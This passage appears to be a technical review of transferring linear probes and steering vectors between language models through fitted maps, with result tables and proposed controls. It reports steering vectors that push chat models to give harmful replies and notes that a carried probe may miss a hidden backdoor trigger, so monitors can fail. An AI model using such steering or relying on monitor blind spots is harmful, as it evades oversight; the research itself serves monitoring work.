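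The new probe's weights, Nᵀw, are the same as those from a regression that predicts the old probe's score directly from h_B. This is because least squares predicts each entry of h_A separately, and its solution is linear in the values it predicts. The same holds with a penalty on large weights. So a tester with a single probe doesn't need the whole map, and can fit a regression from B's hidden states to the old probe's scores on unlabelled text. The method is likely to fail if the texts rarely involve the concept, because the scores then vary mostly for other reasons, and the regression fits that variation instead.

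### Models of different sizes from one family

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) paired a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Pythia with 70 and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion. Models within a family share a tokenizer and training data. For each pair, they fixed a layer of the smaller model and chose the layer of the larger one whose hidden states correlated best with it. They fitted a map in each direction between these layers, training the two maps together with a penalty that encouraged each to undo the other.

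The maps were tested by running one model up to the chosen layer, mapping its hidden state into the other model, and using that model's remaining layers to finish the prediction. On web text, GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium has a loss of 2.77. Starting in small and finishing in medium gave a loss of 3.08, about the same as small alone. For Gemma, starting in the 2-billion-parameter model and finishing in the 9-billion-parameter model gave a loss of 3.28, much worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

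Carrying a probe is less demanding than carrying everything the later layers need. The earlier result, in which a carried probe nearly matched the larger model's own probe, is for the Pythia pair, and the accuracy is an average over eight classification datasets.

A good average for a pair of models can hide concepts that carry over badly. Chen and colleagues also carried steering vectors between the two Gemma models to change the language of their replies. For some languages the carried vectors worked about as well as the target model's own, and for others they did almost nothing, with better results for more common languages. In GPT-2, features of sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, carried over fairly consistently, while features of meaning tended to carry over either very well or very badly. "This request is harmful" is a feature of meaning, so its probe could carry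 over badly even between models with a good average.

Mapping between related models doesn't always require text. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a least-squares map between two models' unembeddings, which carried steering vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter one. The label-free recipe based on logit distance uses the same kind of map for probes. Unembeddings and probe weights change in the same way under a linear map, so this map is strictly correct for probes. It is accurate for steering vectors only if it is close to a rotation, apart from an overall change of scale.

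### Models from different families

Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, between every pair of models in both directions. They fitted the maps on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text, using layers a little before the middle, and carried over probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment. The table shows the results for truthfulness as shares of what the target's own probe or steering vector achieved. For probes, the share is calculated from the AUROC above 0.5, so zero means chance.

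| From → to | Probe, correct rule | Probe, steering rule | Probe, rotation only | Steering vector, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

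Across both concepts, the carried probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, the carried probe's is 0.88 to 0.93, which is good for a probe that needed no labels from the new model. However, AUROC understates the gap between the two probes when it is near its upper limit. Measured by d′, the carried probes kept only 65 to 79% of the separation.

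Steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of their effect, less than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases by the first measure and in 9 by d′. This is only weak evidence that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. A share of AUROC and a share of a steering effect are different quantities, and part of the loss may come from the maps, which explained 48 to 70% of the variation in hidden states on new neutral text but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The 12 cases also come from only three models, so a peculiarity of one model would affect eight of them.

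Every attempt to carry a probe into Gemma with the steering rule failed. Sadeghi and Becker found that this rule tends to produce something close to the target's difference of means, and Gemma's difference of means hardly separates the classes, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness. The rotation avoided this problem on truthfulness because the steering and probe rules give the same result for a rotation. On sentiment, the rotation did worse than the affine map at carrying probes into Gemma, keeping 57% and 76% instead of 86% and 91%.

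They also found that a carried steering vector can work without resembling the target model's own. In the two sentiment cases with Gemma as the target, the carried vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector but still produced about 70% of its effect.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, report far better results for steering. They carried vectors for eleven concepts among the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Without steering, Llama 2 gave no harmful replies to the test prompts. With its own harmfulness vector, 96% of its replies were harmful, and the rate was the same with a vector from either of the other models.

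Most of this success may come from fitting each concept's map on the same texts that defined its steering vector. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, least squares can reproduce the target's hidden state for every text exactly. The source's steering vector is a weighted sum of differences between its hidden states for those texts, so the map turns it into the same weighted sum of differences between the target's hidden states. In that case the target receives essentially its own steering vector, whether or not the two models represent the concept similarly.

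A second experiment avoids this problem, because the maps came from texts about a different concept. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies.

| Target | No steering | Own vector | Carried vectors, map from the same concept | Carried vectors, map from another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 96 | 96, 96 | 94, 36 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0 | 88 | 90, 88 | 42, 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 100 | 96, 98 | 38, 64 |

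Huang and colleagues emphasise that carried vectors nearly always beat no steering, even with the second kind of map. This is evidence of shared structure, but on harmfulness most of those vectors lost more than half of their effect. Their finding that a vector from a model with 0.5 billion parameters could steer one with 7 billion calls for the same caution, since that map also came from the concept's own texts.

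Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, used only final hidden states. In their classification tests, they trained a linear classifier on one model's text embeddings and applied it to another's through an affine map. The models included commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Cohere. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 5.8 points when they fitted the map on the task's own training texts, and much further when they fitted it on Wikipedia and film reviews. The table gives the range over three pairs of models, in percent.

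| Task | Target's own classifier | Map from unrelated text | Same, plus 128 task texts | New classifier from 128 labelled texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question (TREC) | 95–97 | 58–66 | 81–87 | 78–83 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 62–78 | 45–64 | 49–73 | 35–62 |
| Encyclopedia topic (DBpedia) | 99 | 54–80 | 94–97 | 78–93 |
| News topic (AG News) | 92–93 | 71–86 | 88–89 | 87 |

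The 128 extra texts need no labels if they are used only to fit the map. Using them this way recovered most of the loss on encyclopedia topics. On news topics, labelling the same texts and training a new classifier would have worked almost as well.

Gorbett and Jana also fed the mapped final states of one chat model into another's output layer. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 7B answered 70% correctly and Llama 3 8B 58%. Decoding Qwen's mapped states through Llama's output layer gave 68 to 70%, so the map preserved nearly all of Qwen's accuracy on these questions. For longer replies, success depended heavily on whether the two tokenizers split text in the same way. The tokenizers matched on at least 67% of tokens in the pairs that worked and at most 24% in the pairs that failed. A probe may depend less on the tokenizer, since it doesn't produce tokens.

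When they repeated the multiple-choice test with hidden states from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the models, accuracy was 0%. They conclude that models are linearly compatible only in the last layer or two. This can't be right for probes, because Sadeghi and Becker's maps connected middle layers and kept most of the probes' accuracy. The output-layer test requires a map to preserve much more than one concept. An output layer is also trained to read final-layer states, so it might well fail even on the target model's own middle-layer states.

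### A weaker result in small models

A newcomer to the field posted a less encouraging test on an online forum in 2026. It covered six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. The first part measured similarity with CKA, which compares how similar texts are to one another in one model with how similar they are in another. CKA is 1 if the two models' vectors differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. The highest CKA for any pair of layers was 0.91 between the two Llama models and 0.18 to 0.22 between models from different families.

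The second part tested classifiers carried through maps fitted on 10,000 general texts. A sports news classifier carried from the smaller Llama to the larger was right 97% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the larger model's own classifier. From Gemma to Qwen, accuracy was 71% on sports news, 64% on toxicity and close to chance (50%) on sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker's carried probes had kept at least 86% of the above-chance AUROC on sentiment.

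Several differences could explain the gap:

- The models were much smaller, and larger models may agree more.
- The maps joined later layers, the 18th in Gemma and the 23rd in Qwen, chosen because their CKA was highest. High CKA doesn't imply that a particular concept carries over.
- The score was accuracy, which suffers if the threshold is wrong. With Gaussian scores, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 is right 82% of the time at the best threshold, but only 59% if the threshold is off by 1.8 standard deviations.
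- Many of the maps had a limited rank, and overfitting may have affected the others. A map fitted on the sports-news task itself did worse between Gemma and Qwen than the one fitted on general text, which suggests unstable fits.

The number of texts is a less likely explanation, since Sadeghi and Becker used only slightly more. The classification test covered only one pair of families, so it can't separate these causes. Repeating the test on middle layers and scoring it with AUROC would be an easy first step.

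### Controls for a carried probe

A carried probe can score well for uninteresting reasons or badly for fixable ones. These comparisons help to tell which:

- **A new probe on the target.** Trained on the same labelled texts, it shows how much a linear probe can get from the layer. A second one, trained on only 100 or so labels, shows whether the map saves any work.
- **A map fitted on shuffled pairs.** Each text's hidden state in one model is paired with a different text's state in the other. A probe carried through this map should do no better than chance. A single shuffled map may hit a useful direction by luck, so it is better to average over several. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a shuffled map and a random direction as controls when carrying concept vectors between models, and tests only on concepts that played no part in fitting the map.
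- **An orthogonal map.** This allows only rotations and reflections, or their nearest equivalent when the lengths differ. If it does as well as the affine map, the models agree on more than linear readability, because such a map can't stretch some directions relative to others.
- **Texts unlike those used for the map.** Fitting on neutral text and testing on harmful requests shows what the map can do without help from the domain. If adding unlabelled requests to the fit raises the score a lot, the map was at fault and the target encodes the concept better than the first result suggested.

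The random map used by Huang and colleagues is a weaker control. On questions with two possible answers, it moved the probability of the relevant answer close to 50%, whatever it had been before. For the concept of coordinating with other AIs, Llama 2's probability of giving that answer rose from 30% to about 50%, which looks like successful steering but may only show that the random map disrupted the model. A shuffled map, or a random direction scaled to the same length as the carried vector, would be a fairer comparison.

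### Why separately trained models agree

Two models can have a small KL divergence between their output distributions and still have dissimilar embeddings. But a linear map can often carry a probe between models from different companies, so something other than a small KL divergence must make their embeddings similar.

The best-known proposal is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it, increasingly capable models converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data or modality. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the supporting evidence. Researchers have found similar representations in networks with different random starting weights, widths, architectures and tasks,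 and even between vision and language models. The similarity grew with model size and performance.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the usual measurements exaggerate this trend. Wider models get higher similarity scores by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, the paper estimates how unrelated representations would score under the same procedure and counts only the excess. After this correction, most of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Models still matched in which inputs were close neighbours, and the paper calls this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

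Neither agreement on neighbours nor CKA establishes whether a linear probe will carry over to a second model. Agreement on neighbours is too weak a test. Bending a sheet of paper doesn't change which points are close together, but a flat boundary may no longer separate the same two groups. CKA is stricter than necessary, since stretching one model's hidden states along some direction lowers it even though every linear probe still has an exact counterpart. A loss of CKA after correction is therefore compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's results, which are not evidence that overall geometry converges.

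*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and warns that some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations. It suggests a more modest reading, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. A spurious cue in both training sets could then carry over as easily as the intended concept, so a carried probe needs checks for surface cues as much as the original did.

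The clearest evidence that data can produce the similarity comes from models trained on no common text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that each learned a single language from a separate corpus, with a separate vocabulary. The average CKA between their last layers was 0.78 on translated sentences and 0.17 on randomly paired ones. The score on translated sentences rose steadily as the training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. It was higher for related languages, at 0.82 for English and German compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and difference in syntax was the best single predictor of the score.

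Zhou and colleagues also fitted a rotation on translated sentences and used it to copy an English model's hidden state into a German model during a question about a capital city. The German model's prediction then changed in most cases to the English model's answer. Maps more flexible than a rotation reproduced the hidden states more closely but were worse at matching sentences with their translations. These models had the same architecture, which might account for some of the agreement, but the main findings also held for five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups.

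Training may also contribute. Nielsen and colleagues built their counterexamples by reassigning unembeddings among outputs, and there is no obvious reason why gradient descent would favor such a rearrangement. Their networks became more alike as they grew wider. Language may also allow less rearrangement than their counterexamples, in which one output had nearly all the probability on every input. Many texts have several plausible continuations, and two models that are close in KL divergence must give those continuations roughly the same relative probabilities. A token that is unlikely after one text is usually plausible after another, so many of the relations between tokens are constrained by at least some texts. This argument is informal, and it applies directly only to the final layer.

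If shared data is the main cause, probes should carry over best for concepts that occur often in both training sets. Chen and colleagues' results with common and rare languages fit this prediction. We would have much less reason to expect a match for a concept that a developer introduced through private fine-tuning, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. A probe from another model could fail to detect such a concept even if the new model encodes it well.
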